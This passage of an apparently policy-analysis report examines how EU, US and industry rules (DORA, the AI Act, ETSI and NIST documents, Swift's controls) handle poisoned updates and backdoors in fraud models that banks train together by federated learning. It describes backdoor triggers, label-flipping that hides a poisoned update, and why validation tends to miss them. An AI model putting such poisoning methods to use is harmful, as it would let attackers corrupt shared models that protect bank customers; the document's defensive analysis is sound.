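Some duties apply whether or not a system is labelled high-risk. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. That includes the teams that run the fraud model, but training them is not the same as testing the model for backdoors.

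One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each one and, if it reflects the law accurately, has its reference published in the Official Journal. The deadline for writing the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU.

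The cybersecurity standard has missed that deadline too. Its draft, prEN 18282, dates from May 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, took public comments until July 15. The draft's catalogue entry lists publication for January 12, 2027, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The quality management standard was apparently the first of the AI Act standards to complete the process. It became applicable on October 14, 2026, three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard could have legal effect by spring 2027, leaving banks some months to prepare.

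To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC may publish a draft after a positive round of comments, without a formal vote, and deal with the comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, a bank that asked for rules on shared training in its comments may have to wait for the second edition.

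### What the two European standards require

ETSI, a third European standards body, has already published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. This voluntary standard applies to AI systems of every kind, so the banks could use it for both models. It divides duties among developers, system operators and "data custodians", and one organisation can have several roles. Each member bank would be a custodian of its own records and an operator of the finished model, and would probably share the developer's role with the coordinator.

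All three must check and clean training data, but only "based on their access" to those data. This is sensible in ordinary training, but in federated learning the coordinator has no access to any records, so it has almost no duty to check data, and each bank checks only its own. The standard defines poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. Its most specific rule on poisoning requires developers to document where their public data came from. ETSI has a good reason for this rule, which is that people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and the same reason applies equally to a bank's private records.

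Several other provisions would help the consortium:

- Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model's components. If the ten banks compared theirs, they would notice a coordinator that had sent one of them an altered model.
- Developers should treat a major update of the system as a new version and repeat the security tests. ETSI doesn't define "major", so the banks would have to decide whether that means every round, every tenth round or every release.
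- Operators should be able to restore a known good state, such as an earlier model.
- Anyone who uses an outside provider must examine it first, and should make sure that it follows the standard too.

The last of these makes the examination compulsory for anyone who claims to follow the standard, but only recommends that the provider itself comply. A consortium could require compliance from the coordinator and all ten members.

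The standard allows for a system with several data custodians, but its example is a company that combines its own data with public databases. It never mentions federated learning or contributions from organisations that can't see each other's data. ETSI's 2021 report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* does have a section on federated learning, among the technologies for preserving data integrity.

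The draft prEN 18282 looks more demanding. It has separate chapters on data poisoning and model poisoning, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Other chapters cover testing resistance to poisoning, red teams and acceptance criteria. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is adequate. Most of the IEEE and Chinese documents lack such criteria for poisoning.

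The draft's scope repeats the AI Act's definition of model poisoning, so it is equally unclear about updates. Neither the scope nor any chapter heading mentions training across several organisations, though a clause in the chapter on model poisoning could still cover it. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the consortium would need another source for its rules on certificates and encrypted connections. On suppliers, the draft's scope covers the pre-trained components that a provider builds on, while ETSI's text deals with the provider as a company. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use an alternative and justify it in their documentation. This would allow a consortium to explain why it can't inspect individual updates under secure aggregation, but the provision may be too lenient.

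### Whether these rules are enough

The law is arguably vague about federated learning on purpose, and rightly so. DORA protects the integrity and authenticity of data, whatever technology a bank uses. A law that had prescribed Krum or the trimmed mean in 2022 would now oblige banks to use defences that XFED weakens, and changing it would take years. DORA instead requires banks to follow technological developments and keep up with current methods of managing risk (Article 13(7)), so they must do more as attacks improve. Article 4 adjusts the requirements to a bank's size and risk. Every bank also stays fully responsible for what it buys, so the customer of bank B can always hold bank B to account.

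The opposite argument is that all ten banks can comply and still run a poisoned model. For example, bank A protects its keys and tests its systems every year, but an intruder still breaks in. The coordinator averages the updates correctly, as its contract requires. Bank B tests the new model, finds its accuracy normal and deploys it. All three have met their obligations, and none had a specific duty to check whether bank A's update contained a backdoor.

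The second argument is the stronger one for the fraud model, though "nobody answers" overstates it. Bank B answers to its supervisor, but for something it can't inspect. The coordinator might be able to inspect it, but owes only what the contract specifies. For the credit model, the AI Act will narrow this gap if the banks name one provider and give it the power to test and reject updates, but not if they become ten providers.

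The banks can fix this under existing law. If fraud screening counts as a critical or important function, Article 30(3) of DORA already requires them to put precise performance targets in the coordinator's contract. One target could be the share of backdoors that the coordinator catches when an independent tester plants them in a copy of the system. Choosing the number is difficult because neither DORA nor ETSI's standard includes a suggested figure, and a small bank negotiating alone would have little basis for insisting on its own.

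## United States rules and guidance applied to the same consortium

If the ten banks were American, no single law would cover what DORA covers in the European Union. Several federal agencies supervise banks, and states also supervise some of them. Much of what supervisors expect of a bank's models is in guidance, which the three main federal supervisors rewrote in April 2026, making it easier for a bank to ignore.

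### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

American banks used to manage the risk of faulty models under SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. The Federal Reserve, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and the FDIC (which insures deposits) replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the agency's examiner handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

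The new text covers the consortium's fraud model. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new, but a footnote applies its principles to other AI models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a group that probably includes the two large members but not some of the small ones. It can still be relevant to a smaller bank with complex models and a lot of exposure to them. A small bank that screens every payment with a shared model might fit that description.

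The agencies have promised that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which weakens banks' usual incentive to follow it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore couldn't criticize bank B just for skipping a recommended validation step, but could if skipping it was itself unsafe.

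The agencies' reason is that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. That is sensible for a model that one bank builds and uses, but less convincing for a shared model, because if bank A relaxes its controls, the other nine banks also run the resulting model.

The guidance's section on outside products covers "data, parameter values, or complete models". In federated learning, an update consists of parameter values, so bank B could treat the other banks' updates as outside products without the argument over "pre-trained components" that can arise under the EU's AI Act. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive an outsider's code, data or methodology, but still expects it to understand the model's design, "development data" and performance. It doesn't explain how a bank should understand data it isn't allowed to see.

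The agencies may return to the subject. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI.

### Validating a model trained on other banks' records

The guidance divides validation into three parts: checking that the model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use. Bank B can do most of the first, since all ten banks agreed on the model's shape, its inputs and the training rule.

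The second works for ordinary errors. Suppose a small bank holds back 400,000 of its 4 million payments for testing, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. It then has 400 frauds, which is enough to measure the share the model catches to within a few percentage points. But the test would almost certainly miss a backdoor. Take the trigger from the earlier example, an amount ending in 37 cents and a time between 3:00 and 3:10 a.m. If payments were spread evenly over amounts and times of day, the expected number of frauds with the trigger in the test data would be

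$$400{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{144} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.03 .$$

The bank has about a 3% chance of seeing one or more. If all ten banks held back a tenth of their payments, the expected number would rise to 0.7 and the chance of seeing one or more to about 50%. Even then, one missed payment among 10,000 frauds would look like an ordinary mistake.

Comparing the shared model with another model is more promising, and the Federal Reserve suggests this for models whose theory is hard to examine. Bank B could keep the fraud model it had trained alone, run it alongside the shared model on live payments, and have staff review payments that its own model scores high and the shared model scores low. These would include a gang's payments if bank B's own model recognised that type of fraud. The comparison is therefore weakest for unfamiliar frauds, which bank B joined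 the consortium to detect.

The guidance also allows outside parties to validate a model, so the ten banks could hire one validator together. The validator could inspect each bank's records on that bank's premises and report to all ten without moving any data. It could also ask the coordinator to train a version of the model without bank A, then look for payments that this version and the original score differently.

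The validator can make up payments that contain the trigger instead of waiting for real ones. For one typical fraud, it could score every combination of 100 cent endings and 144 ten-minute periods, which is only 14,400 payments. A trigger that combined four or five facts would require far more, and the validator wouldn't know which facts to vary. Some of the differences in score would also come from legitimate knowledge that only bank A had, so a person would have to review them.

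The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. Bank B's experts may have that standing inside bank B, but they can't change a model that belongs to ten banks. For a challenge to be effective, the consortium's contract would have to let a member or the joint validator block a release.

### Suppliers, logins and incident notices

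The three agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", including joint ventures. It is broader than DORA, which may not cover the relationship between two member banks. The guidance gives bank B good reason to examine bank A before joining and to monitor it afterwards. Banks may share this work, so joint reviews, one per member, could replace 90 separate ones. This document is also only guidance, but the Bank Service Company Act gives federal supervisors the legal power to examine a company that performs certain services for banks, which could include the coordinator.

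The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to protect customers' information. Banks follow guidelines from their own supervisors. The Act's best-known regulation, the Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sets similar requirements, but only for financial companies that those supervisors don't oversee, such as mortgage brokers. It might also cover a coordinator that processes financial data. The drafters of both sets of rules had customer records in mind, not model parameters. But a careful bank would protect model updates in the same way, since a coordinator may be able to recover records from them.

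New York goes further with Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of the state's Department of Financial Services, which binds firms the department licenses. National banks don't need a licence from the department, so the regulation can easily bind some members of a consortium and not others. In Project Aikya, for example, BNY's main bank had a New York charter and J.P. Morgan's had a national one. Part 500 protects personal information and any business information that could seriously harm the firm if someone tampered with it. The parameters of a model that decides which payments to stop seem to fit that description. If they do, the coordinator is a supplier with access to protected information, and a bank bound by Part 500 must set that supplier's minimum security practices.

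Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for any individual who uses any of the firm's information systems, with limited exceptions. The Safeguards Rule has a similar requirement. The employee who starts the federated training therefore needs a second factor. After that, a training machine logs in to the coordinator every night, and neither rule specifically requires the machine to have a client certificate, a hardware module for its key or attested software.

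A bank that discovers an intrusion may have to tell several authorities, on different schedules:

| Rule | Who must give notice | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank supervisors' incident rule | Banks, to their main federal supervisor | An incident that seriously disrupts or degrades banking operations, or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this |
| The same rule | Service providers, to the affected banks | Serious disruption or degradation of the service for at least four hours, or its likelihood | As soon as possible |
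| New York's Part 500 | Firms licensed by the department | Among other things, an incident likely to do material harm to normal operations | 72 hours |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Covered non-bank firms, to the FTC | Someone acquires unencrypted information on at least 500 customers without permission | 30 days |

A fraud model that stopped working for a week would probably trigger the first of these. A backdoor that cost each bank $60,000 over three months might trigger none of them, because it would involve no theft of customer records, no disruption to operations and no slowdown in the coordinator's service. As in Europe, a duty to warn the other members would have to come from the consortium's contract.

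Part 500 is more useful after a cybersecurity event, because it requires firms to keep at least three years of the audit trails they use to detect and respond to serious events, compared with six months of logs under the Chinese payment association's manual.

### What NIST writes about poisoned updates

None of these rules mentions a poisoned update. For guidance on this, an American bank has to turn to voluntary documents from NIST, the federal standards institute. The most directly relevant is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also known as AI 100-2, which classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. NIST has published it in final form.

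NIST (2025) defines federated learning much as the field does and warns that "compromised clients can send malicious updates to poison the global model." It describes robust aggregation rules designed to exclude such updates, but notes that motivated attackers can get around them. Clipping and differential privacy help somewhat, but they usually reduce accuracy and "do not provide complete mitigation".

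It observes that attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of participants, and that most backdoors fade if the compromised participants don't take part regularly. These observations are less reassuring for a bank than for a phone maker, because one bank is already 10% of the consortium and trains in every round. Attackers can also make a backdoor last longer by placing it in the parameters that the model uses least.

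NIST also acknowledges limits on defences against attacks through training data. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets every record that shares certain facts, for example all payments to accounts less than a month old. With tabular data, the attacker can do this by changing labels, and needs to poison only a number of records proportional to the size of the group. NIST cites a proof that no general defence against this is possible. It also cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. For example, a fraud model may correctly learn that payments of a certain size on the last Friday of the month are wages, and nothing in the model itself distinguishes that rule from one planted by a gang.

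The document also lists real poisoning attacks, though none involved banks. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to let their messages through. The closest parallel to a consortium is VirusTotal, a service to which many organisations submit suspicious files. Someone submitted slightly different samples of one family of ransomware, and the service began to misclassify that family. Both attacks relied on the operator continuing to update the model with new data, as the ten banks would.

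A technique called poison forensics might help the banks after such an attack. Once a bad payment gets through, investigators trace the model's mistake back to the training records that caused it. In an ordinary system they can search the whole training set, but no one in the consortium has the whole set, so each bank, including the one with the intruder, would have to search its own records.

AI 100-2 is a good list of attacks to test against, and the consortium could attach it to its contract. It doesn't specify how much resistance to poisoning is enough.

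### Two more NIST documents, still in draft

NIST is working on two documents that are closer to instructions. It renamed both in autumn 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so a bank may have to search for each under two names.

The first adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies use to organise their security work, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It aims to secure AI systems, use AI for defence, and resist attacks that use AI. Its recommendations are meant to be "technology-neutral", so banks would have to work out what each one means for a model update. NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, but the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*,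 still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks that regulators might use the voluntary profile as a benchmark, which could happen but is unlikely before NIST finishes it.

The second document is a set of control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) outlines an overlay for predictive AI, the category that includes fraud detectors, and proposes to link each control to the attacks in AI 100-2. The outline's sample entry uses AML.011, one of the codes for model poisoning. If NIST carries this through, a bank could look up model poisoning and find a list of controls against it, which would be an improvement.

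The two planned examples are a company that predicts when its equipment will need repair and an employer that screens job applicants. In each, one organisation runs the process, using a model on its own computers or a supplier's. Some of the proposed controls would still suit the consortium, including event logs, penetration tests, records of where components came from and differential privacy. Others would need rethinking. For example, restricting inputs to trusted sources would not stop an intruder at bank A from sending updates, because the consortium already trusts that bank.

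NIST planned to publish the first overlay for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. As of its October 20 update, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline.

The Treasury and the financial industry also issued an AI risk management framework for the sector in 2026. It is voluntary as well, so it can help a bank organise its controls but gives the other nine banks no means of enforcing them.

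### What FinCEN allows banks to tell each other

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from privacy lawsuits when they share information to catch money laundering or terrorist financing. A clarification FinCEN issued on June 12, 2026 extends this protection to suspected fraud. Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, explains that a bank no longer has to identify laundered proceeds before sharing information. The Treasury Department lists examples of what banks may share, including security camera footage, internet addresses and warning signs such as a new payee followed by a large transfer. Pape also reports that, by FinCEN's count, most of the information banks already share under the programme concerns fraud.

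Section 314(b) probably doesn't cover the model updates that banks share in routine training. The statute protects the sharing of information about people, organisations and countries that a bank suspects, whereas an update reflects millions of payments, nearly all of them innocent, and names no suspect. *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives some support for the opposite reading, because it notes that FinCEN sets no limits on the type of data or the means of communication. The consortium should still make sure that its updates are lawful on other grounds.

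The protection is uncertain even for plain facts about a suspect. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official whom Pape quotes, points out that the statute's text doesn't mention fraud and that no court has tested FinCEN's interpretation. The FDIC has since backed that interpretation, according to Sidley's *Beyond AML*, but a court could disagree with both agencies.

Section 314(b) could nonetheless help against poisoning, because it lets banks check each other's labels. Suppose an intruder at bank A labels payments to a gang's accounts at bank B as legitimate. If bank B suspects the accounts, it can tell bank A. If bank A's fraud team then finds that every payment to those accounts is labeled legitimate in its training data, it has good reason to investigate. The check works only when the sender's and recipient's banks are both members and at least one of them suspects wrongdoing.

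Two conditions affect how the banks build the model. They may use the information they receive only against money laundering and the fraud behind it, so they couldn't use it in the shared credit model. They also may not reveal that a bank has filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN. If a bank used these filings as its fraud labels, an attack that recovers labels, such as the one by Diana and colleagues, would reveal that a report existed. Labels from another source, such as confirmed customer complaints, would be safer.

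### One scam, several labels

X9, the body that develops American financial standards, is trying to get banks to describe fraud in the same way. In June 2026 it announced a forum on all types of payment fraud because of gaps in how fraud is "described, categorized, reported and mitigated". Firms that aren't X9 members can join for free. The first monthly meeting was set for September 10, according to Glenbrook's *New X9 Payment Fraud Forum Kicks Off September 10*.

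A Federal Reserve work group was already surveying the industry on a common fraud classification in 2019, according to minutes from FedPayments Improvement (2019). PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that inconsistent definitions still make it hard to combine fraud data from different banks. OrboGraph, which sells fraud detection software, gives an example in its post *X9's New Payment Fraud Forum Takes Aim at Fragmented Fraud Data*. A criminal takes over a company's email account and tricks a customer into paying a false invoice. One bank may record this as email compromise, another as account takeover, a third as supplier impersonation, and a fourth as a payment the customer authorised under false pretences.

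These four names don't cause problems for a model that only separates fraud from legitimate payments, as long as every bank counts all four as fraud. Some banks may not record the last one as fraud, though, because American law generally makes a bank refund electronic transfers that a consumer didn't authorise, but not those the consumer was tricked into making.

In logistic regression, one of the simplest fraud models, training on a payment changes each parameter in proportion to

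$$(y - p)\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is a fact about the payment, $p$ is the model's current estimate of the probability of fraud, and $y$ is 1 if the label is fraud and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two banks have identical scam payments and $p$ is 0.5. The bank that labels them as fraud changes the parameter by $0.5\,x_i$, and the bank that doesn't changes it by $-0.5\,x_i$. The two banks agree on every fact about the payment and cancel each other out.

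Suppose the consortium's two large banks don't count authorised scams as fraud and the other eight do. The large banks hold half of the records, so if these scams are spread evenly, half will be labelled as fraud and half won't. The model can then do no better than give such a payment a score of about 0.5. If the banks stop only payments that score above 0.8, all ten will let these scams through, including the eight that labelled them as fraud.

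This is a serious data quality problem, and it also helps an attacker hide. An intruder at one of the small banks could relabel its authorised scams as legitimate. That bank's update would then point in the same direction as the two large banks' updates for the parameters concerned, and the coordinator would have no reason to suspect it. If all ten banks used the same definition, the update would differ from the other nine. Cleaning the training data would be difficult for the same reason, because the usual methods, as NIST explains, rely on poisoned records looking different from ordinary ones.

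The coordinator could still phone the small bank and ask why its update had changed. But without a common definition of a scam, the bank could reasonably answer that it had changed how it classifies scams, and its own staff might believe that.

X9's forum could supply the categories, but the banks in a training consortium would still have to decide which ones count as fraud and how long to wait before treating a payment as legitimate, because victims often report a scam weeks later. They would also need a log of every change to a label and who made it. If an intruder relabelled 5,000 payments in one night, the banks could easily spot it in that log, though it would be hard to spot in the update.

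## How a common baseline could be set: Swift's mandatory controls as a precedent

X9's forum is voluntary, and so are most of the documents that cover shared training in any detail. But banks have at least once accepted compulsory security controls from a body that isn't a regulator. Swift introduced them after thieves used its network to rob a central bank.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On the night of February 4, 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment orders worth about $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of Bangladesh's dollar reserves. The orders arrived with valid authentication because the thieves used the Swift credentials of Bangladesh Bank's staff. Malware on the bank's machines deleted records of the orders and stopped the confirmations from printing, and the Bangladeshi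 weekend was about to begin.

The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30. One of the five sent $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, but a bank handling the transfer queried it because the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and Bangladesh got that money back. The other four, worth $81 million, went to accounts in the Philippines, and much of that money then disappeared through casinos.

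Authentication had worked as designed but stopped none of the fraudulent orders. Checking the content of the orders saved the other $870 million. A coordinator that receives a poisoned update under bank A's valid certificate is in much the same position as the New York Fed, except that a list of parameters contains no misspelled words to raise suspicion.

When Swift announced its response, it stressed that the frauds had occurred in customers' local environments and that nobody had compromised its own network or software (*Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*, FF News). That was a fair defence of the network, but it also showed that each bank had been looking after its own machines while every other bank had to trust the messages those machines sent.

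### What Swift demanded of its customers

Swift launched its Customer Security Programme in 2016 and published the first set of controls in April 2017. Some controls are mandatory, and others are advisory, meaning that Swift recommends them and may make them mandatory later. Every customer has to declare each year how far it complies. (Swift calls this declaration an attestation. It has nothing to do with the remote attestation that processors provide.) According to Swift's *Understand Controls* and Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, a yearly cycle goes like this:

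1. In July, Swift publishes the next version of the controls, a year before it takes effect.
2. Each bank works out which of five types of connection to Swift it has, because the type determines which controls apply.
3. The bank puts the controls in place, and an independent assessor checks them.
4. Between July and December of the following year, the bank submits its declaration. A new customer has to do this before it goes live.
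5. Supervisors can see in a dedicated application which of their banks have no valid declaration, fail a mandatory control or skipped the assessment.

The assessor can be an outside firm or a separate department of the bank, such as internal audit. Other banks can see whether a bank has published a declaration and can ask for the details, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. Every year Swift also requires some randomly chosen customers to hire an outside assessor.

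BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that a bank that fails to comply with Swift's mandatory controls stays on the network, but its counterparties can see its status and Swift tells its supervisor. Expulsion would be a drastic punishment for a missing control, because it would largely cut the bank's customers off from international payments.

Banks have until December 31, 2026 to declare whether they comply with the current version, which has 26 mandatory and six advisory controls. The 2024 version had 25 and seven, according to Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024*. The newest mandatory control protects data passing between a bank's Swift systems and its back office, usually by encryption. It applies to new connections in 2026, and BDO expects it to cover older ones in 2028. Phasing it in gives banks time to budget but leaves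 a known weakness open for years.

### How many banks comply

Swift announced that 89% of customers had submitted a declaration by the first deadline, at the end of 2017, and that those customers sent over 99% of the messages on its main service. The share was again 89% for 2021, according to Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022). It was 86% at the end of 2023, according to *Swift* (2024), a report by the National Bank of Belgium, the central bank that leads Swift's oversight. In the same report, 84% reported meeting every mandatory control, but it is unclear whether this means 84% of all customers or of those that had submitted a declaration. In the second case, it would be about 72% of all customers.

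Swift had about 11,800 users that year, so roughly 1,650 had no valid declaration. Those users send very little of the traffic, but a thief needs only one badly protected bank, so share of traffic is a poor measure of safety. It would be an equally poor measure in a training consortium, where a small bank's update can carry a backdoor just as a large bank's can.

Deloitte's experience suggests that the independent assessment matters a good deal. In more than 200 assessments in 2025, it found that 80% of large financial institutions failed at first, and only 10% still failed after making repairs. Deloitte sells these assessments, and it describes the 80% inconsistently. It says in one place that these institutions failed their initial assessments, and in another that they weren't compliant with "any assessed controls", which is hard to believe of large banks. Even on the milder reading, many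 banks would have wrongly declared compliance if nobody had checked.

The National Bank of Belgium reports that Swift had trouble identifying the right supervisory authority in countries with several, and that the authorities that did join the programme used its data less than expected.

### Did the controls reduce theft?

Swift told its overseers that since the beginning of 2021 no customer had reported anyone sending a fraudulent message over the network. This record covers roughly three years and is the best evidence that the programme works. An earlier sign of improvement came three years after the theft, when Swift found that the typical attempted fraud had shrunk from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million, according to a summary by FF News. Smaller attempts could mean that thieves had become weaker, or that they had learned to stay below the amounts that attract attention.

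The programme can't be given all the credit, because Swift also introduced tools that flag and block unusual payments, and shared details of attacks among its customers. Thieves may also have found easier targets elsewhere. Nor is the timing a reason to credit the independent assessments in particular, since the clean period began in January 2021, months before Swift launched the assessment rules in the middle of that year. The controls probably helped, but nobody can say by how much without a comparable group of banks that did not have to follow them.

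A training consortium could not measure success by reported attacks in the same way. When thieves send a false payment order, money leaves an account and the owner eventually complains, but banks may record the losses from a planted backdoor as ordinary missed fraud. Three years without a reported poisoning would therefore be much weaker evidence of security than three years without a reported theft.

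### Do the controls cover training a model?

Swift's controls apparently do not cover model training. The outline of Swift's training course on the 2026 version lists seven groups of controls, such as restricting internet access, protecting credentials and planning for incidents, and none covers this. BDO writes that Swift has responded to advanced AI by urging banks to apply the existing controls faster, without adding separate ones for AI. That response addresses criminals who use AI to find weaknesses, which is a different problem from banks training a model together.

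The programme mainly covers the machines that handle Swift messages, and a bank's training machine usually isn't one of them. If the training machine copied payment records directly from the Swift systems, the new encryption control might apply to that connection. Encryption would protect the records in transit, but it wouldn't stop anyone from changing the fraud labels after the records arrived.

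Much of the programme would still transfer well. Banks could separate the training machine from office computers, as they already do with their Swift systems. The credential controls could require each bank to keep its private key in a hardware module. A log of changes to fraud labels would fit among the controls for detecting unusual activity in systems and transaction records. But Swift's controls offer no precedent for checking an update from a bank that has followed all of them.

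### Proposals for shared training

*DPFedBank*, a paper by university researchers He, Lin and Montoya (2024), is the most direct attempt to write such rules for banks. It proposes that every bank add noise to its update before sending it, along with a long list of policies. Banks would have to use certificates and multi-factor authentication, train inside protected hardware, and encrypt their connections with TLS 1.3. The coordinator would monitor updates for unusual patterns and keep a reputation score for each bank. Outside auditors would inspect the software regularly, and a committee of member banks would decide on rule changes and handle incidents.

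The list covers more of the consortium's problems than Swift's controls do, and the committee and legal agreements would give someone the authority to enforce it. But several of the policies conflict. The coordinator is supposed to examine the statistics of each bank's updates, but also to combine the updates under encryption without being able to read them. Systems such as Lancelot show that a server can compare encrypted updates, but He and colleagues do not explain how their monitoring would do so. They also tell banks with distinctive customers to add more noise. This would make those banks' updates even more unusual, so the monitoring system could lower their reputation scores because they followed the policy.

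There is a more basic problem with the noise. If $s$ is the most that one record can change an update, He and colleagues give the required amount of noise as

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} ,$$

but the algorithm they set out for banks to run uses only $s/\varepsilon$. With a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000, the square root is about 4.8, so a bank that copied the algorithm would add roughly a fifth of the noise that the formula requires. An auditor who merely checked that the bank had implemented the published algorithm would pass it. A compulsory baseline would need someone to test the text itself before banks had to follow it.

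He and colleagues call their policies effective, but they report no experiment and name no bank that has adopted them, so the design is best read as a draft checklist.

Canadian authorities have discussed common testing with the industry, but as a way to reduce the risks from outside suppliers of AI. In October 2025, the country's banking supervisor (OSFI), finance ministry and central bank and the Global Risk Institute held a workshop on AI and financial stability for more than 50 experts. OSFI's report on the workshop, *FIFAI II*, describes a poll on how to reduce these risks, in which participants could choose two answers. A law to regulate the suppliers got 52%, common testing and certification 44%, better disclosure 33%, and mandatory incident reporting only 4%.

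These percentages come from a small group, so 44% is probably about two dozen people. The question also concerned companies that sell AI services to banks, which would include a commercial coordinator but not bank A. The participants' opinions don't bind OSFI or anyone else. The poll suggests only that common tests have support among people who would have to run or pass them. The weak support for incident reporting is a problem for a consortium, because if one bank doesn't report an intrusion that poisoned the shared model, the other nine will keep running it.

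So neither proposal has given banks a baseline they must meet. The Singapore guide includes a useful test of known, unknown and revoked certificates, but it is also only advice.

### Who could make a baseline compulsory

A network operator can set a common baseline through its membership terms. Swift is well placed to do this because the same terms apply to its customers in more than 200 countries, a reach no single supervisor could match. Its customers also own it and choose its board, which makes the rules easier to accept. If Swift later trains fraud models on real transactions, it could require every participating bank to meet extra controls for training.

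In that case Swift would be writing security rules for a system it also ran, including the rules for checking the coordinator. Outside oversight would help, and it has recently become stronger. Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium explains in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2025) that central banks used to supervise Swift by persuasion, but a Belgian law now gives the National Bank powers of enforcement. According to Swift's *Annual review 2024*, the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, with a transition until the end of June. It covers Swift's governance, operational risk and resilience to cyberattacks, but neither source mentions shared models when describing it.

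A central bank can also impose a baseline on the users of a payment system. The Swiss National Bank introduced one in 2022 for every participant in SIC, the Swiss interbank payment system, and the first independent assessments followed in 2024, according to PwC's *Your guide to SWIFT and SIC EPS attestations 2025*. This is a good precedent for a consortium within one country. If ten banks came from several countries, their supervisors would have to agree on the same text, or the banks would again face the differences between DORA and the American rules.

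A standards body has no power to enforce a baseline, but it can write one that others make mandatory. Swift bases its controls on recognised standards such as ISO 27002 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so much of the content already existed and Swift made it mandatory. Less of the content is ready for shared training, because existing standards include so little on testing updates.

The ten banks could also write the baseline into their own contract, which would be the quickest way. They could threaten suspension more credibly than Swift can, because a bank suspended from training for a month could keep using the last approved model, with little harm to its customers. But they might hesitate to suspend one of the two large banks, because they would lose a quarter of their training records. The contract should therefore require suspension without a vote when a bank fails certain tests.

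| Who sets the baseline | Why banks would comply | Main weakness for shared training |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | They need the network, and other banks can see their status | The operator may also run the training |
| Supervisor or central bank | Legal powers, or control over access to a payment system | Its authority usually ends at the border |
| Standards body | Only if a law or contract requires it | No means of enforcement |
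| The banks' own contract | They want the shared model and can face suspension | Large members have more bargaining power |

The banks could combine these routes by starting with a contract and giving their supervisors access to the results, as Swift does. Supervisors have made little use of Swift's data, so the banks should also expect to explain the results to them.

### Why every member should meet the same minimum

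Suppose seven of the ten banks each have a 1% chance per year of an intruder taking over their training machine, and the other three have a 6% chance. If the intrusions are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{7} \times 0.94^{3} \approx 23\% .$$

If the seven careful banks halve their own risk, the total falls only to about 20%. If the three weaker banks instead cut theirs to 1%, the total falls to just under 10%. In this invented case, a careful bank gains more when its partners improve their security than when it further improves its own.

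The weaker banks have too little reason to improve on their own. Suppose a control costs a small bank €50,000 a year and prevents €200,000 of expected fraud, spread evenly over the consortium's ten members. The consortium as a whole would benefit, but the small bank would pay the full cost and save only €20,000. It would sensibly decline unless the others required the control or helped pay for it.

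### Three objections

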